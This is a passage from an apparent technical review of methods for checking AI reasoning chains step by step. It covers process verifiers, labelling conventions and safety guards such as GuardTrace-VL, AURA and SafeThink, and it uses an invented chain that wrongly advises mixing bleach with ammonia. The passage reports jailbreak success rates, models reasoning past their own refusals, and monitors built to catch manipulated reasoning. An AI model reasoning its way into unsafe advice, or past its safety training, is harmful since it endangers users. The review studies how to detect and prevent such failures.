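|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | "It is a glass cleaner, so it is safe with bleach" | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Contradiction | "The left-hand bottle is bleach", then "Neither bottle is bleach" | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Circularity | "They are compatible because they are safe together, and safe together because they are compatible" | 52.9 | 81.7 |
| Redundancy | "As noted, the left-hand bottle is bleach" | 50.5 | 80.2 |
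| Unsupported certainty | "The label is half hidden, so there is definitely no ammonia" | 64.2 | 86.1 |
| Drift from the question | "Glass cleaner leaves fewer streaks than soap" | Not tested | Not tested |

The verifiers did worst on redundancy, which isn't surprising, because they usually learn only to separate right steps from wrong ones, and a step that repeats a true fact is still true. Developers who want to catch redundant steps probably need a separate label for them. Song and colleagues treat circularity as a form of redundancy, but it does more damage because it makes an unsupported claim look supported.

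Their category for overconfidence covers only false statements made with confidence. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, also limits the category to steps that contradict the patient's history using words such as "definitively", and has a separate category for steps that contradict each other. A verifier can catch confident false statements by checking the evidence. But a step can also be too certain without being false. In an example from *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles with planted errors, the chain states that several edges of a shape cancel out and then declares option B the answer "without further checking". The chain doesn't show that option B is right, though it might be.

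### Is a sound step wrong if its premise is false?

Published labelling schemes differ on a step like step 4, as noted earlier, so a builder has to choose among three conventions before collecting any labels:

| Step | Judge the inference alone | Pass errors on | Stop at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left bottle is bleach | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Right bottle has no ammonia | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
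| 3. The products are compatible | Wrong | Wrong | No label |
| 4. Mix them | Correct | Wrong | No label |
| Number of wrong steps | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Step 3 is wrong even when judged alone, because it doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. Only step 4 differs between the first two columns, but it's the step that could hurt someone.

Judging only whether each step follows from the ones before shows where the reasoning broke, but it can label dangerous advice "correct" if the advice follows from an earlier mistake. Marking every step that relies on a mistake as wrong avoids that, but it hides the difference between a new mistake and an old one. Stopping at the first error avoids having to decide how to label the later steps, but it gives no information about them. *ProcessBench* (2024), a widely used test on text-only mathematics, stops there because correctness after the first error can be "ambiguous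 or debatable".

A builder can avoid most of this by recording both whether each step's inference is valid and whether its premises are correct. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) developed PARC, the premise-picking method described earlier. Their paper, *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, gives a step like step 4 its own label, "accumulation error". Once the judge has checked each step against its premises, a program follows the links between steps and relabels any step that passed but depends on one that failed.

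The tests used wrong solutions to grade-school problems. When GPT-4o read all the earlier steps and had to name the type of error itself, it caught 13% of the accumulation errors. With PARC it caught 45%. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 12% to 58%. Both models accepted fewer correct steps with PARC, with GPT-4o falling from 95.8% to 94.2% and Llama from 96.8% to 88.8%. Much of the gain probably comes from the program, since the judge no longer has to recognise an accumulation error. But the program can only pass on errors that the judge found, so PARC still missed about half of the accumulation errors.

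*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method in which weakly supported claims count less as premises for later claims. ARES goes through the chain many times. On each pass, it keeps each claim as a premise with a probability equal to how strongly the premises kept so far support it. A claim's score is its average support over all passes.

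Suppose step 3 survives 20% of the passes, and step 4 has support of 0.9 when step 3 is present and 0.1 when it isn't. Step 4 then scores

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A judge that saw every earlier step would give it 0.9. But the averaging takes many calls. By the paper's formula, scoring four claims to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 254 passes.

On very long synthetic chains, ARES reached an F1 of 90.3, which was 27.6 points above the best alternative. On PRMBench, with the small model Qwen3-4B as judge, it scored 63.6, while simply showing the same model the whole chain scored 67.5. The convention for labeling steps that follow an error may explain part of this gap. PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, and the first error comes around step 8, but only 2.1 steps per solution are labeled wrong. The labels therefore rarely count a step as wrong because it depends on an earlier error,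 and a method that does count such steps as wrong may score lower.

### When a model corrects itself

Suppose the bottle chain went on:

5. Wait, the label on the right does list ammonia.
6. The user should not mix them.

If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the verifier learns to reject the two steps that fix the problem. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a new and sound approach. Under these rules, steps 2, 3 and 4 would be wrong, and steps 5 and 6 correct.

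The "first error" is still step 2, since a later correction doesn't make it true, but the answer no longer depends on that step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests treating a chain as a graph of claims, from which the model can delete a claim when it backtracks. On that view, the final argument about the bottle contains no error. Someone choosing among several answers mostly needs to know whether the final argument holds. For a user who reads the whole chain, step 2 matters too, because the user may stop reading before step 5.

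To see how existing verifiers cope, Yang, He and colleagues collected text-only solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some had no errors, and others contained errors that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each verifier accepted the solutions:

| Verifier | No errors | Errors, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
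| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of those rejections may be justified at the level of steps, since the solutions did contain errors. Yang, He and colleagues then trained a verifier on labels that followed their two rules. It scored an F1 of 82.8 on individual steps, compared with 76.8 for the best existing verifier. The test labels appear to follow the same rules, which would favour the new verifier.

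Benchmarks differ on whether a model must find every error or only the first. ProcessBench requires only the earliest error, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports results that way. Wang and colleagues designed VisualProcessBench to require every error, because models had begun to correct themselves. VisualProcessBench also includes neutral steps, which are labelled neither right nor wrong. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) leaves these out of the score, and a benchmark builder who stops labelling at the first error should likewise leave out the steps after it.

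The word "wait" doesn't prove that a model has corrected itself, so the verifier also has to check which version of the claim the later steps use. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models mostly confirm the answer they already had when they look back over their work. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction", where the model edits the wording and then continues with the original mistake. If step 5 mentioned the ammonia but step 6 still recommended mixing, the correction would have had no effect.

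### Scoring a chain as a tree

Once a builder knows which premises each step uses, the chain becomes a tree. Wang and Zang (2025), in *RPTS*, use this to calculate a single score for the chain, the Reasoning Process Tree Score. The leaves are pieces of evidence from the image or text, and each conclusion sits above the evidence and conclusions it draws on. A conclusion's height *h* is the number of links on the longest path down to a leaf. Each step gets a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*:

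*w* = λ^|*h*_f − *h*|

RPTS = Σ(*w* × *s*) ÷ Σ*w*

The builder picks *h*_f, the height that gets the most weight, and λ, which controls how quickly the weight falls at heights further from *h*_f. Wang and Zang use *h*_f = 1, which favours the steps closest to the evidence, and λ = 0.9, which keeps the weight above 0.5 up to a height of 7.

With invented step scores, the bottle chain works out like this:

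| Step | Height | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left bottle is bleach | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2. Right bottle has no ammonia | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3. The products are compatible | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 4. Mix them | 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Total | | 3.71 | | 2.10 |

The result is 2.10 ÷ 3.71 = 0.57. Wang and Zang treat a chain as flawed if it scores below 0.5, so this one passes. Step 4 gets 0.9 because the scorer judges each inference on its own premises. The weighted average then lets good steps make up for bad ones. Setting λ to 0 isolates one height at a time, which is more informative here. The scores are 0.55 for height 1, 0.3 for height 2 and 0.9 for height 3, which points to step 3 as the worst inference.

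For steps that read the image, the scorer measures how closely the wording matches a reference conclusion. That could be a problem for step 2, because "contains ammonia" and "contains no ammonia" are worded very similarly. For other steps, GPT-4 judges whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises. If the score is below 0.5, GPT-4 judges the step again using all the text evidence and earlier conclusions. The scorer multiplies this second score by 0.8 and uses the result if it is higher than the first score. On 200 hand-scored examples, GPT-4's scores differed from the hand scores by 0.095 on average.

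The researchers wrote 390 reasoning problems that need both an image and text, and counted how many right answers remained after dropping those with flawed reasoning chains. GPT-4o's accuracy in English fell only from 86% to 84%, but Llava-Next-7B's fell from 62% to 32%. The size of the drop depends on the settings. For InternVL2-26B, the share of right answers with low scores ranged from 10% to 18% as λ varied with *h*_f fixed at 1.

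Some models had high tree scores but poor accuracy. Llama-3.2-90B scored 0.77 in Chinese but got only 56% of the answers right. Wang and Zang suggest that weaker models drift from the question or repeat themselves, though each step can still be logical. The score therefore misses two of the six failures in the first table.

### Picking the one sound chain

*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests seeing and reasoning together by asking a model to choose a chain instead of writing one. Each candidate chain describes a starting condition, an event and an outcome. Only one fits the photograph or video and also makes causal sense. Each of the others breaks exactly one of those requirements, either by mentioning something that isn't there or by getting cause and effect wrong. The test has four candidates for each of about 5,600 photographs and five for each of 2,100 videos.

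| | Photos, single-step | Photos, multi-step | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 47.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0% | 40.2% | 32.0% |
| People | 87.6% | 79.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5, without the photo or video | 14.6% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| People, without the photo or video | 24.7% | 18.3% | 4.4% |

The last two rows show that the wording alone doesn't give away the answer. But guessing should be right 25% of the time with four candidates and 20% with five, so scores near zero suggest that the harder items require more than one correct choice, or that the false chains sound more plausible than the true one. Either way, the video scores are hard to compare with chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's single-step score on photographs is 58.0% in one experiment and 46.2% in another, so small gaps between models mean little. All these models date from 2025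 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The design could show whether a model's mistakes come from perception or from logic, but the results tables give only overall accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues read 100 failures from each of two models. On photographs, the most common problem was restating what the picture shows without advancing the argument, which accounted for 42% of Qwen's errors and 54% of GPT-5's. Contradictions made up only a few per cent. If this pattern holds more widely, a continuity check that looks only for contradictions will miss most errors.

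### Comparing a chain with a reference

Another way to check a chain of reasoning is to compare it with a reference solution. Barrios and Jin built their benchmark, CRYSTAL, by giving four models the correct answer to each of 6,372 questions and having them write the reasoning. A program merged similar steps into one list per question, a fifth model checked each list, and a person approved it. The lists average 11.6 steps.

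To score a new chain, a program pairs its steps with reference steps of similar meaning. Precision is the share of the chain's steps that find a partner, and recall is the share of the reference steps that do. Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models tested:

| Model | Steps written | Precision | Recall | Matched steps in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.3 | 93% | 48% | 64% |
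| GPT-5-mini | 7.6 | 98% | 67% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.6 | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1 | 70% | 77% | 58% |

Barrios and Jin call this "cherry-picking", meaning that models write a few safe steps and leave out the rest. But high precision doesn't show that the steps are true, because the program accepts a pair at a similarity of only 0.35 (identical sentences score 1), so a false step could easily match the true step it contradicts.

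The last column shows the longest sequence of matched steps that appear in the reference order, not necessarily next to each other, as a share of all matched steps. In Barrios and Jin's own table, six of the nine models that meet their standard for "competitive" keep between 62% and 67% of their matched steps in order, and only the last three in the table above fall below 60%. This contradicts their statement that no competitive model keeps more than 60% in order.

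These figures may depend more on how the references order their steps than on how well the models reason. GPT-5 matches about five steps per question and scores 64%, while five steps in random order would score 56% on average. It is more likely that many orders are equally good than that GPT-5 writes its reasoning in nearly random order. For example, reading the right-hand bottle before the left-hand one doesn't make a chain worse, but on a four-step list it would lower the chain's order score by a quarter. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their measure doesn't record which steps depend on which.

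Scoring against a reference can also penalise shorter reasoning. One question asks which way a dog is walking. The reference has six steps, including the direction of the head, the angle of the body, the motion blur and the leash. A model that wrote only "The dog's head is turned to the right" and "It is walking from left to right" would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 33%, although it left out nothing it needed.

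Barrios and Jin give three replies to the objection that their references include too many steps. Gemini's recall of 77% shows that high coverage is possible. Commercial models that had no part in writing the references show the same pattern as the rest. Models that write few steps have very high precision, so they agree with the references and only leave steps out. None of this shows that the omitted steps were necessary. Gemini reached its recall by writing 17 steps per question, and if the references are too long, every model will have low recall, regardless of who wrote them. The paper does list missing valid routes among its limitations. The problem is more serious if the match score is used as a training reward, which Barrios and Jin also tried, because a model could then increase its reward by padding its reasoning.

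The obvious remedy is to write several reference solutions for each problem and use the score from the best match. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems. But experts found a second distinct solution for only 72 problems and a third for 14, so about three quarters still have a single reference.

The STEPSTEM references also include drawings as steps, and a model that writes only text scores zero on those steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the highest accuracy on problems with text answers (38.3%), but its correct solutions averaged only 42.9 out of 100 for process. GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator averaged 68.8 for process on its wrong solutions.

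A verifier that checks each step against the premises that step relies on doesn't need a reference solution. Song and colleagues tested whether such verifiers accept unfamiliar routes by giving 14 of them 165 alternative solutions without errors. The verifiers scored 95.3 on average. A verifier that approved every step would have scored 100, so the test shows that these verifiers tolerate other routes but doesn't show that they would find a mistake in one.

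## Screening steps for harm

Catching step 4 of the bottle chain, "The user should mix them", is the job of the risk check. It has to tell apart three kinds of line that a chain about cleaning products might contain:

| Line | What it does | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Pour both bottles into one bucket" | Gives a dangerous instruction | Fail |
| "These two products are compatible" | Contains nothing dangerous, but moves the chain toward a harmful answer | Fail |
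| "Bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas, so the user should keep them apart" | Discusses a danger in order to prevent it | Pass |

A filter that looked for alarming words would misjudge all three steps. It would pass the step about the bucket and the false claim of compatibility, but flag the warning about toxic gas.

A check on the final answer misses a dangerous instruction in a reasoning step whenever the answer is harmless, as in the earlier case of the locked distribution box. It can catch harmful advice in the answer, but only after the model has written it.

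### One verdict for the whole chain

The distribution box example comes from the work on GuardTrace-VL, a guard model (a model trained to flag unsafe content) with 3 billion parameters. It reads the image, the question, the chain and the answer together. To build its data, Xiang and colleagues started with text questions in eight risk categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm. They paired most of the questions with images, some ordinary and some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safety training). Three open-weight models wrote chains and answers, and three commercial models wrote more for the test set. Filtering about 30,000 raw cases left 9,862 for training and 2,000 for testing.

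Each case has one of three labels, which roughly match the rows of the table above. A case scores 1 if the model gives detailed guidance for doing harm. It scores 0.5 if the model shows an intent to help but gives no concrete steps, or gives innocent advice that someone could misuse. It scores 0 if the model refuses or offers a safe alternative.

Three vision-language models each wrote an analysis of every case and then voted on its label. In the final training set, all three agreed on 4,625 cases and only two agreed on 4,950. In the other 287, each model chose a different label, and human experts picked one correct analysis and one typical wrong one. Experts also reviewed every test case. On a sample of 150 test cases, leaving out three-way splits, the majority vote matched the experts 95.3% of the time.

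Having the voters write an analysis made a large difference. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, agreed with the experts on 79.3% of a sample of training cases when it gave only a label, and on 90.0% when it also wrote an analysis. The share of its flags that were correct rose from 61% to 88%, but the share of unsafe cases it caught fell from 84% to 78%.

The guard then went through three stages of training:

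| Stage | What the guard learned from | Average F1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 47.7 |
| 1. Imitation | Analyses and labels from the 4,625 unanimous cases | 90.7 |
| 2. Preference training | The majority's analysis set against the minority's, for the 4,950 split votes | 92.1 |
| 3. Preference training on hard cases | 287 cases settled by experts, and 726 that the guard still got wrong according to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 93.1 |

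Preference training raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Both rounds helped, but imitating the unanimous cases accounted for 43 of the 45 points gained.

On the same 2,000 cases, GPT-5 scored 88.9 and LLaMA-4-Guard, the best of the existing multimodal guards in the test, scored 79.6. Labels of 0.5 and 1 both count as unsafe in these scores. GPT-5 received the same instructions as GuardTrace-VL but was not trained on the labels, and LLaMA-4-Guard probably applied its own definition of harm. Some of GuardTrace-VL's lead may therefore come from learning what Xiang and colleagues count as harmful, especially in the 283 test cases labeled 0.5. However, half of the test cases came from benchmarks outside the training data, and GuardTrace-VL still scored between 91 and 93 on those.

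The evidence that the guard needs the picture is weaker than the paper suggests. Xiang and colleagues gave text-only guards a caption in place of each image. On the subset with jailbreak images, the text-only guard ReasoningShield reached an F1 of 88.85, compared with 92.39 for GuardTrace-VL. The two guards had different training, so the picture may not account for all of that 3.5-point gap. Training one guard on images and an identical one on captions would be a fairer test. Captions also work only if they mention the detail that matters, and a caption such as "two bottles of cleaning product" would leave out the ammonia.

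GuardTrace-VL gives one verdict per case. If it flagged the bottle chain, its label would not show that the problem is at step 2 or that step 4 is the dangerous line. A builder could rerun it after each new step and note when the verdict changes, but it learned from finished cases, so its verdicts on unfinished ones might be poor. It might also miss this chain, because its training questions come from collections of harmful requests and the person with the two bottles is asking an innocent question.

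### Labelling what each sentence does

*HarmThoughts* instead labels single sentences. It covers 56,931 sentences from 1,018 text-only chains by four open-weight models, and each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning. Ten labels mark harmful behavior, such as overriding an impulse to refuse, assuming that the user has a good motive, supplying harmful knowledge, or explaining how to avoid detection. Three mark sentences that protect safety by noting a risk, citing a rule or offering a safer alternative. The other three are neutral.

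Some labels depend on later steps. The sentence "This activity is illegal" counts as noting a risk if the model goes on to refuse, and as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. A verifier that scores steps as they arrive can't yet determine which label applies. It could mark the sentence as unresolved and come back to it a few steps later.

Detectors did well at separating harmful sentences from the rest but much worse with all 16 labels. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

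| Detector | Harmful or not | All 16 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the policy model's internal activity) | Above 85 | 46 to 50 |
| Two other methods that read internal activity | 70 to 80 | 25 to 42 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | – | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with examples | – | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | – | 64 |

Part of the fall is unavoidable, because 16 labels allow more mistakes than two. Macro-F1 also weights every label equally, although supplying harmful knowledge accounts for 39% of the sentences and overriding a refusal for only 0.5%. The fine-tuned model labelled 77% of sentences correctly, well above its macro-F1. The detectors also judged each sentence in isolation, which makes it hard to tell a real warning from an empty one. Even so, a high score on "harmful or not" doesn't mean that a detector can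 explain how a chain went wrong. A builder who only wants to stop harmful steps can use the coarse labels, while someone trying to diagnose a model needs the fine ones and should expect many mistakes.

The labels are uncertain too. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using those as examples. The quality check compared how often each label appeared in the two sets, which wouldn't reveal mistakes that cancel out. The benchmark also contains only chains that are at least partly harmful, so its scores don't measure how often a detector would flag a harmless chain.

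A live check that looked only for safety remarks or excuses for complying would give no early warning in most cases, because 70% of the chains that reached harmful content had neither in the five sentences before it. The verifier therefore has to recognise the harmful content itself. Judge models can also fail to return a verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted with examples, returned no usable label for 34% of sentences, and *HarmThoughts* reports that failures of this kind often happen because a judge refuses to process harmful text. A program that treats a missing verdict as a pass may therefore let harmful sentences through.

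The benchmark also includes seven questions on which one model's response was labeled "harmful" overall and another's "partially harmful". In two of the seven, the response with the milder label contained the larger share of harmful sentences, in one case 62.5% compared with 41.7%. This suggests that a safer-looking response can come with worse reasoning, but two cases are too few to show how common that is, and the milder response wasn't safe in either case.

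### Choosing the safest of several chains

The bottle chain is an accident rather than a misuse. *AURA*, by Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, studies accidents of this sort in text. In their example, an assistant suggests that a user who is driving reply to a friend's message right away. Replying to a message is usually harmless, but driving makes it dangerous.

Their verifier gives each step one score for coherence and another for safety. That should suit step 4 of the bottle chain, which is coherent but unsafe. To train it, they had GPT-4o label about 15,000 chains set in 2,550 written situations, and used a judge model to discard doubtful examples. These are the F1 scores on test steps with a natural mix of labels:

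| Verifier | Coherence | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Four process reward models without safety training | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Better of two reward models trained for safety | – | 0.64 |
| AURA's verifier | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The test labels come from the same process as the training labels, which favours AURA. But the low scores in the first row show that a verifier trained to find mistakes can't also serve as a risk check. AURA was less accurate on safety in the middle of a chain than at the start or end, and the middle is where the misread label and the false claim of compatibility appear in the bottle chain.

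AURA uses the scores to choose among chains. The policy model writes two answers, criticises them, and then writes up to eight new chains with that critique in its prompt. The system keeps the chain with the best average score. (The published formula would pick the worst one if taken literally, because it records a violation as 1 and then selects the highest total. A builder should reverse the sign.)

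Adak and colleagues had a judge model decide whether each response was at least as safe as reference chains from their dataset. Averaged over five policy models, 22% of responses passed with no intervention. With the verifier's scores but no critique, 26% passed. With the critique, 49% passed when there were two chains to choose from and 66% when there were eight. Having more chains to choose from clearly helps once the critique is in the prompt. There is no result for the critique alone, so it's hard to say how much of the gain over 22% comes from the scores.

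Human annotators compared 100 pairs of responses and judged AURA's response safer in 81% of them. The average success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks fell from 17% to 10% on one set and from 18% to 10% on another. Scores on two general knowledge tests barely changed.

### Correcting a chain as it is written

AURA waits for complete chains before it chooses one. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, instead intervene while a multimodal model is still writing. Their system, SafeThink, works like this:

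1. The policy model proposes the next step.
2. A guard model scores the chain so far, including that step, from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the step stays.
4. If the score is below 0, the system discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and has the policy model write the step again.

They chose the phrase by testing short alternatives. "Wait, think again" didn't bring the scores above the threshold, so the reminder apparently has to mention safety. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the chain or the answer of any of three responses. On average across the models they tested:

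| | No defence | Fixed safety phrase at the start | SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 44.0% | 31.8% | 5.3% |
| Accuracy on MathVista | 63.5% | 60.9% | 63.5% |

The average response time rose from 7.6 to 7.9 seconds. Using a different guard model gave similar results.

Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this is because a model under attack forms its unsafe plan early and then fills in the details. That explanation fits jailbreaks, where the request itself is harmful, but not the bottle chain, where nothing looks harmful until step 3 or 4. A builder who wants to catch accidents should therefore keep screening through the last step.

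The threshold doesn't have to be strict. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 added little safety but lowered accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4% for one model and from 64.7% to 60.5% for another, apparently because the guard had begun to interrupt harmless mathematics. Legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as which cleaning products to store apart, would be a better test of false alarms, but MathVista has few if any of them. Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee safety. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged about 10% of the responses above it to be unsafe.

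The researchers also tried choosing among candidate steps without inserting the phrase. Even with 20 candidates, the best one stayed below the threshold. AURA's scores also achieved little without the critique. When nearly everything a model is about to write is unsafe, the system has no good step to select by risk score, so it must also change what the model writes.

Both guards in SafeThink's experiments, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, seem to be the 8-billion-parameter versions, which process only text. In the bottle case, such a guard might flag "The user should mix them", but it could not detect the misread label in step 2.

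### Monitoring for corrupted reasoning

"Safety" can also refer to something other than harm. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reasoning safety monitor" that checks whether a reasoning chain is consistent, efficient and free from outside manipulation. The paper explicitly leaves harmful content to other tools.

The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt, running alongside the policy model. Each time the policy model finishes a paragraph, the monitor receives the question and everything written so far, and judges the newest paragraph. The prompt lists nine types of error in three groups:

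| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Reading the question | Misinterpreting it, dropping a condition, mistranslating it into symbols |
| Reasoning | Fallacy, miscalculation, contradiction |
| Managing the process | Going in circles, drifting from the goal, concluding too early |

The monitor returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation. If it judges the paragraph faulty with a high enough confidence score, it stops the policy model. To reduce false alarms, its prompt includes an instruction not to flag guesses and questions, such as "Maybe X is true".

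Qwen3.5-35B, used as the monitor, found the first error in 84.9% of faulty text-only chains, compared with 68.8% for a process reward model trained on mathematics. It named the right type of error in 85.4% of the chains where it found the right place, so it got both right about 72% of the time. Every score comes from chains that contain an error, so the results don't show how often the monitor would stop a sound chain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues leave that to future work, although it is the most important number for a system that cuts off answers. The size of the test is unclear because the paper gives a total of 450 chains but describes taking 50 from each of five sources, which makes 250.

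The monitor can still support a risk check, because process errors may be a sign of tampering. Process errors made up at most 1.7% of errors in ordinary mathematics chains, but at least a quarter of errors under each of four kinds of attack. On the bottle chain, the monitor should flag step 3 but probably not step 4, so a separate harm check is also needed.

### Harm that arises from a combination

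Sometimes a picture and a piece of text are each harmless alone but harmful together. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine with banknotes coming out of it and the words "look like a million bucks", which together hint at counterfeiting. One model described the machine and the words correctly, but treated them as unrelated and called the image harmless.

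This kind of failure was common. The test set contains 1,630 images with text on them, in which harmful images have harmless counterparts with the same picture but different words. A model that understood how the picture and words combine would change its verdict when the words changed. No model, under any prompt tested, judged both versions correctly in more than about 35% of 457 such pairs.

To train models to do better, Saha and colleagues had them write down the evidence, then an inference, then a verdict. A separate language model grades this rationale from 0 to 3 on several points, including whether the inference combines the picture with the text. The grader receives the words that appear in the image, the rationale and the verdict, but it never receives the image. Here is how that would work out for invented rationales about the two bottles:

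| Rationale | Can the grader catch the fault? |
|---|---|
| Describes both products but never considers what happens if they mix | Yes |
| Explains that mixing them produces a toxic gas, then gives the verdict "harmless" | Yes |
| States that the glass cleaner contains no ammonia | Only if the transcribed words include the ingredients |
| States that both bottles are closed, when one is pouring into the other | No |
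| Never mentions a child reaching for the bottles | No |

Under this design, the grader checks continuity and the handling of risk but does almost nothing to check visual evidence. A rationale can earn full marks for sensibly combining a false description of the image with the text. Training offers some protection because the correct verdict is known, and a wrong verdict loses reward and reduces the credit for reasoning. But a false description that leads to the right verdict still earns full credit, and a live system has no known verdict to compare with. The obvious precaution is to check the description against the image before sending it to the grader.

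Saha and colleagues compared the resulting models with models trained only on the labels "harmful" and "benign". When trained on any of three datasets, the resulting models did better on the datasets left out of training in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points of macro-F1. When trained on a fourth dataset, of hateful memes, they did worse in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels in that dataset caused this.

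### When unsafe chains are rare

A guard's test scores can mislead readers about how it will behave in use, because test sets contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than ordinary traffic does. For example, GuardTrace-VL caught 92% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones on three of its four test subsets, as calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and label counts. (The figures for the fourth subset are inconsistent with each other.) More than half of the cases in the three subsets were unsafe, so about 96% of the guard's flags were right.

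Now suppose that only 1% of chains are unsafe, and that a guard catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 chains:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The guard's error rates haven't changed, but safe chains now outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If one chain in a thousand were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

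Catching more unsafe chains would hardly improve the share of flags that are correct. Even if a guard caught all 100 unsafe chains, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, about half of the flags would be correct.

Scoring every step makes the problem worse, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 5% of safe ten-step chains, a verifier whose mistakes are independent could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of steps. Mistakes within a chain are probably not independent, since a verifier that is oversensitive to a topic may wrongly flag several steps about it. The real limit is therefore probably somewhat higher.

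The 5% rate for GuardTrace-VL may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Its safe test cases are mostly careful responses to risky questions, which are easier to mistake for harm than reasoning about homework or travel. Finding out would require running the guard on a sample of real traffic and having people check what it flags.

How many false alarms a builder can accept depends on what happens after a step is flagged. In SafeThink, a false alarm adds a short phrase and causes the step to be rewritten, and the user still gets an answer. In the reasoning safety monitor, a false alarm stops the model partway through.

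## Combining the checks into a decision

Running all three checks on the four-step bottle chain produces up to 12 scores, which a program has to use to decide whether to show the answer, repair it or hold it back. It needs one rule for combining scores across steps and another for combining the evidence, continuity and risk scores.

### From step scores to a chain score

Suppose a verifier has scored three chains. Chain A has nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05, chain B has ten steps at 0.80, and chain C has twenty steps at 0.95. The usual rules give these chain scores:

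| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks chain A, which almost certainly contains an error, above chain B. The geometric mean, the product and the minimum reverse that order. If the scores are true probabilities and errors are independent, the product is the chance that every step is right. But the product falls as a chain gets longer. A chain of five steps at 0.85 scores 0.44, which ranks it above chain C, even though chain C's twenty steps have higher scores.

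In practice, the mean does better than this example suggests. Wang and colleagues generated eight answers to each question with InternVL2.5-8B and used VisualPRM to pick one. Average accuracy was 41.1% when they ranked answers by the mean step score, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum, compared with 32.8% for a single answer. The maximum did worst because most answers contain an early step that scores close to 1. The minimum depends on one score, so a single verifier mistake can give a good answer a low rank, while the mean averages that mistake with the scores for the other steps.

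Wang, Guan and colleagues, who developed EVPV, compared the geometric mean with four other rules, but not with the plain mean or the minimum. With the same policy model, the geometric mean reached 41.7%, and using the share of steps with a positive score reached 41.0%. Giving later steps more weight did worst, at 39.5%.

These experiments measure how well a rule ranks answers, not how well it decides whether an answer is good enough to show. A mean of 0.86 may justify preferring chain A to seven worse chains, but it is a poor reason to show it to a user. I would rank with the mean or geometric mean, then show the winner only if every step passes a minimum score.

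### How false alarms add up

Setting a minimum for every step makes a verifier reject more clean chains, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 2% per step and mistakes are independent, the verifier rejects 21.5% of clean 12-step chains (1 − 0.98¹²). If three separate checks each have that error rate and any of them can reject the chain, there are 36 chances for a false alarm, and the verifier rejects 52% of clean chains.

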